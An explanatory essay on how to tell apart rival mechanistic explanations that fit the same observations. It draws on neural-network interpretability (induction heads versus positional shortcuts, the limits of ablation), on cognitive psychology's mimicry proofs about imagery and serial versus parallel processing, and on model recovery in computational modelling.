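# How to compare rival mechanistic explanations that predict the same observations

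## Capacities, mechanisms and rival explanations

A neural network is a program whose detailed workings come from training rather than from a programmer. Its designers choose the architecture, and a training procedure then adjusts the numerical weights, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the training data. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out how the trained network gets from a question to its answer. It produces mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of which internal parts do what, and in what order, when a network adds two numbers or recalls a capital city.

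A mechanistic explanation has to fit the observations, but a quite different one often fits them equally well. A network that gets every sum in a test right might carry digits the way a schoolchild does, or it might have stored the answers during training. Both explanations predict right answers, so the test can't distinguish between them. Cognitive scientists have had this problem for as long as they have built models of the mind. Interpretability researchers have one advantage, since they can read and change every number inside the system they study, but this helps less than one might expect.

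### Capacity and behaviour

A capacity is what a system can systematically do, stated as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A piece of behaviour is a single thing the system did, and different capacities can produce the same behaviour. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that labels pictures of cats and dogs as "animal". The network could be using an abstract representation of animals that ignores the differences between cats and dogs. It could also be detecting grass, if most animals in the training pictures stood on grass and most other objects did not. The labels alone don't show which capacity the network has, though an observer will be inclined to credit it with the abstract representation.

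Vilas and colleagues want researchers to define the capacity before they explain it. Their running example is factual recall. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), from a fixed domain of facts, say political geography. The capacity takes a triple whose attribute is missing and returns a completed triple that belongs to the domain. This capacity would account for behaviour such as printing "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

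A loose description can credit a network with more ability than it has. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. Calling this an ability to count letters overstates what the test showed. The paper also warns that we can underestimate a network, because a failure may come from the wording of the question and so reflect performance (what the system did) rather than competence (what it is able to do).

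### Levels of explanation

Describing a system's capacity does not explain how the system achieves it. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for information-processing systems, and Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. The computational level states the problem and its ideal solution. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, whose total must not depend on the order in which items are entered. Requirements like this one amount to the rules of arithmetic. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps used to solve the problem. Binary and decimal registers solve the same problem but differ at this level. The implementation level describes what physically carries out the steps, such as cogs, neurons, or the weights and units of an artificial network.

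Vilas and colleagues sketch a candidate algorithm for factual recall. Given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", it raises the scores of attributes associated with the subject (perhaps Paris and wine), with the relation (Paris and Rome), and with the two together. It then combines the scores and returns the highest-scoring attribute, Paris. A network could instead store one entry for each pair of subject and relation and look it up. Both algorithms satisfy the same computational description.

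### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers, networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Because order matters, many models add a positional embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations, while its weights stay the same across inputs.

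Attention carries information from one position to another. At the current position, an attention head computes a score $s_i$ for each position $i$ up to that point and converts the scores to weights $a_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, which add up to 1. It then passes on the sum of what those positions hold, weighted by $a_i$. A score can depend on the token at a position or on where the position is. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the same exponential formula.

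A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers hypothesize carries out a task. They test the hypothesis by intervening on the components. Ablation switches a component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input. If the output changes, the component mattered.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the effect of removing a component does not by itself show what the component was doing. In zebra finches, for example, silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover. The difference arises because sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream. Similarly, after researchers ablate an attention head in a network, later components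 can make up part of the loss, and how much they make up varies with the input. The size of an ablation effect therefore depends on the whole network's response as well as on the head.

### Mechanisms and their rivals

A mechanism consists of parts whose operations and organisation together produce a capacity. Vilas and colleagues take this definition from the philosophy of science, as do Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers often stop once they find a component with a causal effect on the output, without specifying its operation as the definition requires. Researchers in the field also use the term more loosely, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

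Neural networks have been observed to produce the same capacity through different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence item by item and carry a state forward) that had learned to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The paper then identified the smallest set of internal units in each network whose activations, when transplanted from another input, switched the network's answer to the one for that input more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

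*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that runs it. The paper calls two explanations of the same network incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and a way of simplifying the network, but posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A rival mechanism is therefore one that could also produce the capacity but is incompatible with the proposed mechanism at the same level of description.

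The clause about levels rules out many apparent disputes. The statements that a neuron fires and that ion channels in its membrane open and close are compatible, because the second explains how the first happens. Williams and colleagues argue that no single level should be privileged as the mechanistic one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that mixing levels in comparisons caused much of the confusion over whether networks share a way of adding.

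An algorithm that would produce the capacity provides only what philosophers of science call a how-possibly explanation, which shows how a phenomenon could occur in principle. They contrast this with a how-actually explanation, which identifies the mechanism responsible. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of agent on a grid and let them move according to a mild preference, for example that a third of their neighbours should be of their own kind, and segregated neighbourhoods formed. The model undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it doesn't show what caused segregation in any real city.

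Suzuki and Sugawara set two conditions for a how-actually explanation. The model must take the same kind of input as its target and broadly predict the target's behaviour, and its internals must correspond to the target's own mechanism at a suitable level of abstraction. They have models of human language in mind, but the conditions apply equally well to explanations of networks, where the second is harder to meet. They also treat the distinction as a continuum, which seems right because evidence can bring an explanation closer to how-actually without fully establishing it.

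Vilas and colleagues therefore advise researchers to derive concrete predictions from the mechanism they propose and check whether any other plausible mechanism would yield the same ones. If so, they should compare the candidates. The comparison should include only mechanisms that could plausibly explain the capacity, since ruling out an implausible rival does little to support the proposal. At the very least, the predictions should differ from those for an untrained network, because a result that random weights also produce is not evidence of anything the network learned. Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which a proposal would probably fail if it were false.

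### A constructed example: two ways to copy a token

In a small invented example, a network sees a row of digits and predicts the next one. Mechanism 1 finds the earlier occurrence of the last digit and copies the digit that followed it. Mechanism 2 copies the digit four places before the one being predicted.

Given "7 2 9 4 7 2 9 ?", mechanism 1 takes the final 9, finds the earlier 9 in third place and copies the 4 after it. Mechanism 2 counts back four places from the question mark and copies the same 4. The two mechanisms give the same answer for every sequence of this form (four different digits, then the first three again), so running more of them would not show which mechanism produced the answer.

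In the sequence "7 2 9 4 1 7 ?", the last token is 7. The earlier 7 is followed by 2, so mechanism 1 predicts 2. The token four places before the target is 9, so mechanism 2 predicts 9. This input is a discriminating test, meaning an observation for which two rival mechanisms predict different results.

Both mechanisms are easy to build in a transformer. Mechanism 1 is called an induction head, and *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the usual construction from two attention heads in successive layers. The first head attends to the previous position and copies each token's identity one place forward, so the position of the 4 also records that a 9 came just before it. The second head, working at the final 9, gives a high score to any position marked as preceded by a 9 and copies the token there. Mechanism 2 needs a single head whose scores depend only on distance.

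The ambiguity can arise in real experiments. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) used a random sequence of tokens, repeated once, to elicit induction. During the repeat, copying from a fixed distance equal to the sequence's length gives the same tokens as matching.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, built the ambiguity into the training data on purpose. Each of their sequences contains a trigger token twice, and after the second trigger the network must supply the token that followed the first. In training, the stretch of filler before the first trigger is always as long as the stretch before the second. The place of the answer therefore follows from the place of the second trigger. With three filler tokens in each stretch, the second trigger stands in place 9 and the answer in place 5. A network that links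 place 9 to place 5 scores 100% in training, and so does a network with an induction head. (The shortcut here goes by absolute position, where mechanism 2 goes by distance.)

Moving the first trigger separates the two explanations. With one filler token before it and five after the answer, the second trigger is still in place 9, but the right answer is now in place 3, while the shortcut still returns the token in place 5. Kawata and colleagues tested one-layer transformers on 1,024 such shifted sequences. Accuracy tended to rise with the range of filler lengths in the training data, and answers that matched the shortcut's prediction became rarer. This test is useful because the shortcut predicts a particular wrong answer, so a model's errors also help show whether it is using the shortcut.

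Their analysis also explains why varying the filler length helps. Each length strengthens its own link between two positions, so training on many lengths leaves each positional link weaker, while every sequence strengthens the same matching rule. The two mechanisms can also coexist, so the correct explanation of a network may be a mixture of both. After training on a single filler length, the attention weights had a strong positional component and a weaker induction component.

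### Three grades of agreement

Rival explanations can agree to different degrees, and the degree determines what kind of evidence could separate them. At the weakest level, they agree only on the inputs that someone has tested, as the two copying mechanisms do on repeated digits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. Finding an input on which they diverge would give researchers a way to separate them.

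Rival explanations are harder to separate when they predict the same output for every input. In another constructed case, two algorithms compute the function XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and returns 1 if the former is true and the latter is false. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", and returns 1 if either is true. They give the same output on all four possible inputs, so no test of outputs can separate them. But their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second.

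He and colleagues constructed two noisy networks that have the same relation between input and output at the moment of response. One has four units with feedback, and the other is a one-way chain of units. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that moment can tell them apart, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the true network after about 17 trials.

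Two explanations agree most deeply when their predictions still match after researchers change the internal states. The two XOR algorithms do not agree this deeply. When both inputs are 1, replacing the value of "A and B" with its value when both inputs are 0 flips the first algorithm's output from 0 to 1. The same replacement for either intermediate value in the second algorithm leaves the output at 0, because each value is 0 whether the inputs are both 1 or both 0.

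Interventions have settled such questions in animals. In an experiment that Hu and colleagues recount, both halves of a motor region in the mouse brain were active during a delay before movement. Each half might have sustained its activity alone, the two might have been redundant, or each might have needed the other. Briefly silencing one half disrupted the activity, but it recovered quickly. When the experimenters silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. This pattern fits two partly redundant halves, each able to sustain the activity and restore it in the other.

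There is a mathematical reason to expect interventions to distinguish rival models that predict the same observations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers models without feedback loops in which every variable is either 0 or 1 and a rule determines its value from other variables. If two models have different rules for some variable, those rules give different values for at least one setting of the other variables. Fixing the other variables at that setting and observing the remaining one will distinguish the models. If all the rules agree, no intervention can distinguish them.

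The proof assumes that both models have the same variables and that the experimenter can set any of them. With a neural network, someone must first decide which activations stand for which variable of the hypothesised algorithm, and they can do this in many ways. In small networks trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found that different algorithms, and the same algorithm assigned to different locations, passed the intervention tests without error.

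## Mathematical proofs that different mechanisms can predict the same behaviour

Psychologists have to infer mental mechanisms from what people do and how long they take, because they usually can't swap one state of a person's mind for another and watch what happens. In the 1970s several psychologists proved that very different mechanisms can fit this evidence equally well. Their proofs are still useful because they show which extra assumptions would distinguish between the rival mechanisms.

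### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists at the time disagreed about what the mind stores when someone pictures their living room. One camp thought it stores something like a picture, a spatial array of points, and uses a separate code for words. The other thought it stores propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false (such as "the lamp is left of the sofa"), and uses the same format for language.

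John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute. A representation produces no behaviour until some process operates on it, so every experiment tests a representation and a process together. Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of the picture theory, had already made that point. Anderson added a proof that a change of process can offset a change of representation. It runs as follows:

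1. A model of the mind has internal states and three processes. Encoding, $E$, turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal state $E(S)$. Transformation, $T$, turns one internal state into another, and decoding, $D$, turns an internal state into a response.
2. Behavioural experiments reveal only the stimuli, the responses and their timing.
3. A second model uses different internal states but preserves the distinctions made by the first. That is, a one-to-one function $f$ pairs each state $I$ of the first model with a state $f(I)$ of the second, and the second model encodes every stimulus $S$ as $f(E(S))$. A computer must be able to calculate both $f$ and its inverse $f^{-1}$, which leads back from $f(I)$ to $I$.
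4. We can now give the second model a transformation $T^*$ that translates a state back, applies $T$ and translates the result forward again. For any state, $T^*(f(I)) = f(T(f^{-1}(f(I)))) = f(T(I))$. After each step, the second model is therefore in the state that corresponds to the first model's state.
5. We can also give it a decoding process $D^*$ that translates back and then applies $D$. Since $D^*(f(I)) = D(I)$, both models respond identically.
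6. If each step takes the same time in both models, their response times match too.

Anderson argued that the second model need not cheat by running the first one inside itself, though it may seem to. He said the formula only guarantees that a suitable process exists, and that a simpler process can often do the same job. He illustrated this with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. They took longer when the letter was further from upright.

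An imagery model of this task stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a grid in memory. The propositional model stores statements about the letter's strokes, including the direction of each end point from a reference point. For an upright R, one end point lies at 90 degrees and another at 63. To rotate the letter, this model changes all these directions by the same small amount at each step, without rebuilding the grid. Both models need more steps for a more tilted letter. The propositional model could change the angles in one go, but Anderson pointed out that changing them slowly is no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

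The third premise fails when one model's representation omits information that the other's contains. Suppose a description records only that a fork was beside a plate, while a picture shows the fork on the left. No function can recover the correct picture from the description, and asking which side the fork was on would distinguish the two models. Anderson accepted this limit but assumed that propositions can express everything in a picture. If so, the theories he was comparing would satisfy the premise.

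Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, attacked this premise and others. He thought it was a fallacy to assume that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories, and he argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. He also denied that a propositional model is as credible as an image model just because it can account for data that support the image model.

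Anderson had discussed a similar complaint, that one theory predicts a result while its rival only adapts to it afterwards. In his view, psychologists often rely on intuition alone when they say that a result follows from a representation. A rigorous derivation also needs assumptions about processes, so the result supports the representation and process as a pair. This is a large concession if the aim is to find a mechanism, because a mechanism includes its processes. But the result doesn't favour that pair over one that mimics it, because the mimicking pair, once specified, predicts the same result.

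Pylyshyn's response mainly concerns the premise about timing. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he considered "relative complexity evidence" the main kind of evidence for choosing between computational theories of the mind. This evidence comes from comparing how hard different versions of a task are. If a program needs more steps for one problem than for another, people who run that program should take longer on the first. Anderson's mimic can pass this test only because Anderson lets its operations run as fast as necessary, so that any translating back and forth adds no time. Pylyshyn wanted independent evidence about which basic operations the mind has. If those operations and their durations were settled in advance, nobody could adjust the mimic's speed to fit the data.

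Anderson agreed that knowledge of the brain might rule out such adjustments, but thought that psychologists lacked this knowledge. By contrast, researchers who study a neural network know how many layers it has, which limits how many successive steps any proposed mechanism can take before the network produces an output.

### What Anderson thought could still decide

Anderson allowed that direct observation of the brain could settle the matter. He would not have dismissed the discovery of a grid on the brain's surface that matched the picture of an object, but he thought such a discovery unlikely and found the existing physiological evidence too indirect. For example, some studies suggested that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, but a propositional theorist could reply that propositions about visual matters are in the right half.

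Anderson had more hope for parsimony and efficiency as ways to choose between theories. A theory with one format for everything needs only one set of laws, so it would become implausible if verbal and pictorial information turned out to obey different laws. Cooper had reported evidence of such a difference, since complexity seemed to slow people down when they matched verbal material but not when they matched pictures. A model with a single propositional format could reproduce this result only if it processed verbal material more slowly than it could, an assumption Anderson called "outrageously inefficient".

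Evidence like this might show that the mind has two formats, but Anderson doubted that it could show what the formats are. He preferred to build any model that covered the known results, without trying to rule out every equivalent. Experiments can still narrow the choice, because most models don't fit the data, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every model that makes the same predictions.

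### Serial and parallel processing

The proof about imagery is so general that it is hard to see what a pair of mimicking models would look like in detail. James Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, reviews a narrower problem with explicit mathematics. A serial process finishes one item before it starts the next, while a parallel process works on several items at once, although it may finish them at different times.

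In 1966 Saul Sternberg measured how long people took to search a short list held in memory. Response times rose in a straight line with the number of items, and he concluded that people searched serially. His data ruled out one large class of parallel models, in which the average time to process an item doesn't depend on how many others there are.

Exponential finishing times illustrate this. If an item's finishing time is exponential with rate $v$, its chance of finishing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long the work has already taken. The probability that it remains unfinished at time $t$ is $e^{-vt}$, and its average finishing time is $1/v$. When items run in parallel at a rate of 1 per second each, finishing them all takes an average of 1 second for one item, 1.5 for two, 1.83 for three and 2.08 for four. Each extra item adds less time than the one before, so the curve flattens,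 unlike Sternberg's.

But a different parallel model does give a straight line. Suppose the mind processes items at a fixed total rate $v$, which it always divides equally among the unfinished items. The average wait for the next item to finish is $1/v$, so $n$ items take $n/v$ on average. As Townsend recounts, several psychologists had noticed by the early 1970s that parallel models with limited resources could mimic serial ones.

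Mimicry also works in the other direction, as we can see with two items. Let a parallel model process item 1 at rate $v_1$ and item 2 at rate $v_2$, independently and with exponential finishing times. The probability that both remain unfinished at time $t$ is

$$e^{-v_1t} \times e^{-v_2t} = e^{-(v_1+v_2)t}.$$

The first completion therefore occurs at rate $v_1+v_2$. Item 1 finishes first with probability $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$, regardless of when that completion occurs. The other item then continues at its own rate, and because exponential processes are memoryless, its remaining time does not depend on the work already done on it.

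A serial model can copy all of this. It takes item 1 first with probability $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$ and item 2 first otherwise. Whichever item it takes, it runs the first stage at rate $v_1+v_2$. It then processes the remaining item at that item's own rate. For the case in which item 1 finishes at $t_1$ and item 2 at a later time $t_2$, the serial model's probability density is

$$\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2} \times (v_1+v_2)e^{-(v_1+v_2)t_1} \times v_2e^{-v_2(t_2-t_1)} = v_1e^{-v_1t_1} \times v_2e^{-v_2t_2}.$$

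The right-hand side is the density for the parallel model. The same holds when the items are swapped, so the two models predict the same distribution of finishing times, not just the same averages.

With rates of 3 and 1 per second, the first completion takes 0.25 seconds on average in both models. Three times out of four, item 1 finishes first and item 2 takes another second on average. Otherwise, item 2 finishes first and item 1 takes another third of a second on average. The average time to finish both is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1/3$, or about 1.083 seconds.

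Some serial models have no such parallel counterpart. For example, a serial model might be equally likely to start with either item, and process item 1 at a rate of 3 per second and item 2 at a rate of 1 per second. Its first completion then takes a third of a second on average if item 1 finishes first, and one second if item 2 does. A parallel model whose rates stay constant until something finishes can't reproduce this, because its average time to the first completion is the same whichever item finishes first. Townsend notes that, for response times, the mathematical description of the parallel models is often contained in that of the serial ones. In such cases, no response times can support a parallel model and also rule out every serial one. He adds that this containment applies to the descriptions, and that parallel and serial machines still work differently.

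### Selective influence and the interaction contrast

Adding the assumption of selective influence can distinguish mechanisms that otherwise predict the same behaviour. Under this assumption, an experimental change to one item affects only the processing of that item. For instance, if an experimenter makes item 2 easier to see, item 2 should take less time to process, but item 1 should take as long as before.

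In 1995 Townsend and Georgie Nozawa analysed experiments that vary two items in this way. Each item is either slow or fast, which gives four conditions. The interaction contrast of the mean response times is the mean with both items slow, minus the two means with one slow and one fast, plus the mean with both fast. It is zero when speeding up one item saves the same time on average, regardless of the other item's speed.

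With rates $a$ and $b$, an ordinary serial process takes $1/a + 1/b$ on average to finish both items. A parallel process that stops at the first completion takes $1/(a+b)$. One that waits for both takes $1/a + 1/b - 1/(a+b)$, because the earlier and later finishing times must add up to the same total as the two items' own finishing times. If the slow rate is 1 per second and the fast rate is 2, the mean times in seconds are:

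| Rates of items 1 and 2 | Ordinary serial | Parallel, waits for both | Parallel, stops at the first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 1 | 2.000 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.500 | 1.167 | 0.333 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.500 | 1.167 | 0.333 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | −0.083 | +0.083 |

In the serial process, speeding up item 2 always saves half a second. In a parallel process that must finish both items, speeding up one saves less time if the other is slow, because the slow item often delays the response anyway. In a parallel process that stops when the first item finishes, speeding up one saves more time if the other is slow, because a fast one would often have finished first.

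The signs don't depend on exponential finishing times. Gondan's *Interaction contrasts for choice responses* describes the assumptions behind the 1995 results, selective influence and stochastic ordering, as fairly weak. Stochastic ordering requires that, at every moment, an item is at least as likely to be unfinished in its slow condition as in its fast one.

To see why this is enough, we can apply the contrast to whole distributions, as Houpt (2012) does, using the probability that there has been no response by time $t$. Let $A_s$ and $A_f$ be the probabilities that item 1 is still unfinished at time $t$ when it is slow and when it is fast, and let $B_s$ and $B_f$ be the same for item 2. If the items are independent and the process stops at the first completion, there has been no response only if both are unfinished, so the contrast is

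$$A_sB_s - A_sB_f - A_fB_s + A_fB_f = (A_s-A_f)(B_s-B_f).$$

Stochastic ordering ensures that neither bracket is negative, so the contrast can't be negative at any time. For a parallel process that waits for both items, the same calculation gives the negative of that product. Adding up the contrast over all times gives the contrast of the means.

The serial mimic matches the parallel model in each of the four conditions, so it can still produce the parallel results, but only by violating selective influence. Suppose that both items start at rate 1 and the experimenter raises item 2's rate to 2. When the mimic processes item 1 first, that item's mean processing time falls from 1/2 to 1/3 of a second, even though the experimenter did nothing to item 1. The probability that the mimic processes item 1 first also falls, from 1/2 to 1/3.

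A contrast of −0.083 is therefore evidence against serial processing only if selective influence holds. This assumption is plausible when an experimenter changes the brightness of one of two separate items, but less plausible when the items compete for attention. The sign of the contrast also depends on more than whether processing is serial or parallel. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, say researchers must also consider when the process stops, whether the items depend on each other and how the workload affects speed. They complain that psychologists have often confused these properties with the serial–parallel distinction.

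For this reason Townsend recommends using several methods that rest on different assumptions. One method limits viewing time. If people see five items together for 200 milliseconds, a serial process can spend only about 40 milliseconds on each, while a parallel process can spend the full 200 on each. The experimenter compares accuracy in this condition with accuracy when each item appears alone for 200 milliseconds. If accuracy is just as good when the items appear together, the result favours parallel processing. Two early studies using this method supported parallel processing. The method assumes that showing the items one after another doesn't disturb a serial process. Townsend also warns that a few models could still mimic each other.

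Townsend was frustrated that, two decades after the mimicry results, many psychologists still took a rising straight line as proof of serial processing. Some defended this as the simpler interpretation. Townsend replied that simplicity is hard to measure, and that people who call a process serial by convention soon come to believe that it is serial.

### Response-time models that can fit anything

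Mimicry is an even greater risk when a model includes probability distributions that its users can choose freely. Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov examined this in models of quick decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. In a diffusion model, the evidence fluctuates randomly as it builds. In a linear ballistic accumulator, each possible response has its own accumulator, which rises in a straight line at a speed that varies randomly from trial to trial. The first accumulator to reach its threshold determines the response.

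Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, argued that general versions of the major models of choice reaction time can match any set of response times and choices exactly. For example, suppose that a linear accumulator triggers a response when it reaches a threshold of 1, and that someone responds after 0.4 seconds on half the trials and after 0.8 seconds on the other half. An accumulator that rises at 2.5 units per second on half the trials and at 1.25 on the rest reproduces these times exactly. The model can also match any number of errors if the wrong response's accumulator is the faster one on that many trials. If we can choose any distribution of speeds separately for each experimental condition, no response times could count against the model.

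*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) acknowledges that such a model would be unfalsifiable, but argues that this is unsurprising and that nobody in more than half a century of research has proposed a model with such arbitrary distributions. In *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014) object to treating the diffusion model as a special case of these general models. In a deterministic growth model, the evidence follows a fixed path within each trial, so all the variation in response times must come from differences between trials. A diffusion model is defined by noise within each trial.

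These replies are right about the models that psychologists use, which restrict their distributions and can therefore fail to fit the data. But the models' predictions still depend heavily on those restrictions. A good fit supports gradual accumulation only in combination with a particular choice of distributions, much as Anderson's experiments could test a representation only in combination with a process. If a researcher changes the distributions after every bad fit, the fits stop being evidence for accumulation. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they place no limit on the alignment map, the function that matches network activations to the variables of an algorithm.

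Even with sensible restrictions, an experiment may be unable to distinguish two models because their predictions are too close for the amount of data available. Researchers can check this in advance through model recovery, in which they simulate data from each model and see whether their comparison method identifies the model that generated the data.

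## Simulation and model recovery in cognitive modelling

In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) include model recovery in a procedure that runs from designing an experiment to reporting its results. They illustrate it with a simple gambling task.

### Five models of a gambler

A participant chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. Machine 1 gives 1 point with probability 0.2, and machine 2 with probability 0.8. The participant doesn't know these probabilities and can only learn them from the outcomes. Psychologists call this a two-armed bandit task.

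Wilson and Collins compare five models of how the participant might choose. The random responder ignores the payouts and chooses machine 1 with a fixed probability $b$ and machine 2 with probability $1-b$. The win-stay-lose-shift model repeats its last choice if that choice paid and switches if it didn't, but it chooses at random on a fraction $\epsilon$ of trials. Half of those random choices agree with the rule, so the model follows the rule with probability $1-\epsilon/2$.

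The Rescorla–Wagner model learns what each machine is worth. It starts with a value $Q^k$ of zero for each machine $k$, and after choosing machine $k$ and receiving a reward $r_t$ of 1 or 0, it updates that machine's value:

$$Q^k_{t+1} = Q^k_t + \alpha(r_t - Q^k_t).$$

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the reward and the model's estimate, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much of that error the model corrects. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a first payout raises the value from 0 to 0.1, a second raises it to 0.19, and a failure then lowers it to 0.171. The softmax rule turns the values into choice probabilities:

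$$p^k_t = \frac{e^{\beta Q^k_t}}{\sum_i e^{\beta Q^i_t}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely the choices follow the values. Once the values have settled near 0.2 and 0.8, the model chooses machine 2 about 95% of the time if $\beta$ is 5, 65% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and half the time if $\beta$ is 0.

The choice-kernel model has habits but doesn't learn from rewards. For each machine it tracks how often it has chosen that machine recently:

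$$CK^k_{t+1} = CK^k_t + \alpha_c(a^k_t - CK^k_t),$$

where $a^k_t$ is 1 if the model chose machine $k$ on that trial and 0 if it did not. It then applies the softmax rule to these numbers, with its own parameter $\beta_c$. The fifth model combines learning and habit by putting $\beta Q^k_t + \beta_c CK^k_t$ in the exponent, which gives it four free parameters.

The Rescorla–Wagner and choice-kernel models are serious rivals because both can produce a gambler who settles on machine 2, through learning from reward in the first model and through habit in the second. Wilson and Collins insist that every competing model should have a real chance of describing the behaviour, and that researchers should put as much effort into fitting the rivals as into fitting their favourite, though they would prefer researchers not to have one. Even the random-responding model is worth including, since some participants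 press buttons without paying attention, especially when they aren't paid to do well.

### Simulating before fitting

To simulate a model, the researcher first picks values for its parameters. On each of the 1,000 trials, the researcher then draws a choice from the model's probabilities, draws a payout from the chosen machine and updates the model. The aim is to find a qualitative signature, a pattern that one model produces and its rivals don't.

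One candidate is the probability of repeating a choice, measured separately after a payout and after no payout. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the win-stay-lose-shift model repeats 97.5% of its choices after a payout and 2.5% after no payout. A random responder with no bias repeats half its choices in both cases. The choice-kernel model repeats choices often, but its average repeat rate across many simulated gamblers is the same in both cases because its equations do not include rewards.

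Simulation can also expose a misleading signature. A random responder who chooses machine 2 90% of the time ignores the payouts, yet repeats about 88% of choices after a payout and only 65% after a failure. This gap arises because most payouts come from machine 2, which the responder was likely to choose again anyway. A researcher who had only considered an unbiased responder might take the gap as evidence of learning. Measuring repetition separately for each machine removes it.

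If the simulated models all behave alike, Wilson and Collins advise researchers to look for a better experiment. Where possible, they prefer to separate models by qualitative patterns rather than numerical scores. They look for the expected pattern in the real data before fitting any models, and they see almost no point in fitting them if the pattern is missing.

### Fitting and the penalty for flexibility

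Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each choice, given everything that happened before it. A product of 1,000 such numbers can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

$$LL = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(c_t \mid \text{choices and rewards before } t).$$

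For example, if a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 to three observed choices, the likelihood is 0.24 and the log-likelihood is about −1.43.

A computer usually searches for a model's best parameters by moving uphill from a starting guess, and it can get stuck on a minor peak. Wilson and Collins recommend searching from many random starting points and keeping the best result. If one model is fitted this way and its rival from a single starting point, the rival may lose only because its search stopped too early.

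The best log-likelihoods can't be compared directly. Pitt and Myung (2002), in *When a good fit can be bad*, observe that choosing the best-fitting model would be reasonable if measurements contained no error. Real data are noisy, and a flexible model can fit both the pattern and the noise. The combined model in the gambling task can never fit worse than the Rescorla–Wagner model, because it becomes that model when $\beta_c$ is zero. At the extreme, Wilson and Collins imagine a model with one parameter per trial, set to the participant's choice on that trial, which fits perfectly but predicts nothing about any other data.

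Cross-validation deals with this by fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. It tests directly whether the model generalises, but it can be awkward in a learning task, where each choice depends on the trials before it. A common alternative is the Bayesian information criterion:

$$BIC = -2\,\widehat{LL} + k \ln T.$$

Here $\widehat{LL}$ is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters, $k$ is the number of free parameters and $T$ is the number of trials. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With 1,000 trials, each parameter adds about 6.9 to the BIC. The combined model has two more parameters than the Rescorla–Wagner model, so it wins only if its best fit makes the data more than 1,000 times as probable as the Rescorla–Wagner model's best fit does.

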